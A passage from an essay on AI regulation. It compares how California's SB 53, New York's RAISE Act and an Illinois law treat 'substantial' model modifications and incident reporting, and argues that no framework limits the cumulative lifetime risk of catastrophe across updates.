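California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in that report. They must also review their safety framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

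SB 53 does not define a substantial modification. Instead, large developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is large enough to require disclosure, so the criteria are public but each developer sets its own. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it may not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. Computation for later fine-tuning counts toward that threshold, but the law has no similar rule for adding up risk across updates.

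New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach in most respects and takes effect in January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both deadlines start only after an incident. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors examine how a company classifies its updates, they could provide an outside check on which updates count as "substantial", which the other two laws lack.

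### No lifetime figure

None of these laws and policies limits the total probability of a serious failure over a system's whole deployment. The FDA's standard is a reasonable assurance of safety, the EU code's is acceptable risk, and Anthropic rates risk in words such as "low". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for future legislation, none of which is a cap on cumulative risk: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace of development.

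The FDA's plans and Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to measuring lifetime risk, in different ways. The plans account for the combined effect of several updates relative to a fixed reference, and the reports combine the risk from many models. But even a complete set of Risk Reports would not give a lifetime total. Suppose "low" meant at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe before the next report. With a report every three months, ten years of "low" ratings could mean a total risk of about 4%, or much less if the risk in every version came mainly from the same uncertainty.

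Leaving out a number is understandable, because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophic failure well enough to enforce a limit of 1%, and a developer could meet a numerical limit simply by choosing optimistic assumptions. Nuclear regulators face a similar problem with core damage, but they still ask plant owners to estimate the risk and track the cumulative effect of their changes. AI developers could do the same without first agreeing on a limit. Each report would have to give a range for the risk since the last one, state how many steps the models had run, and correct earlier entries using what the company had since learned.
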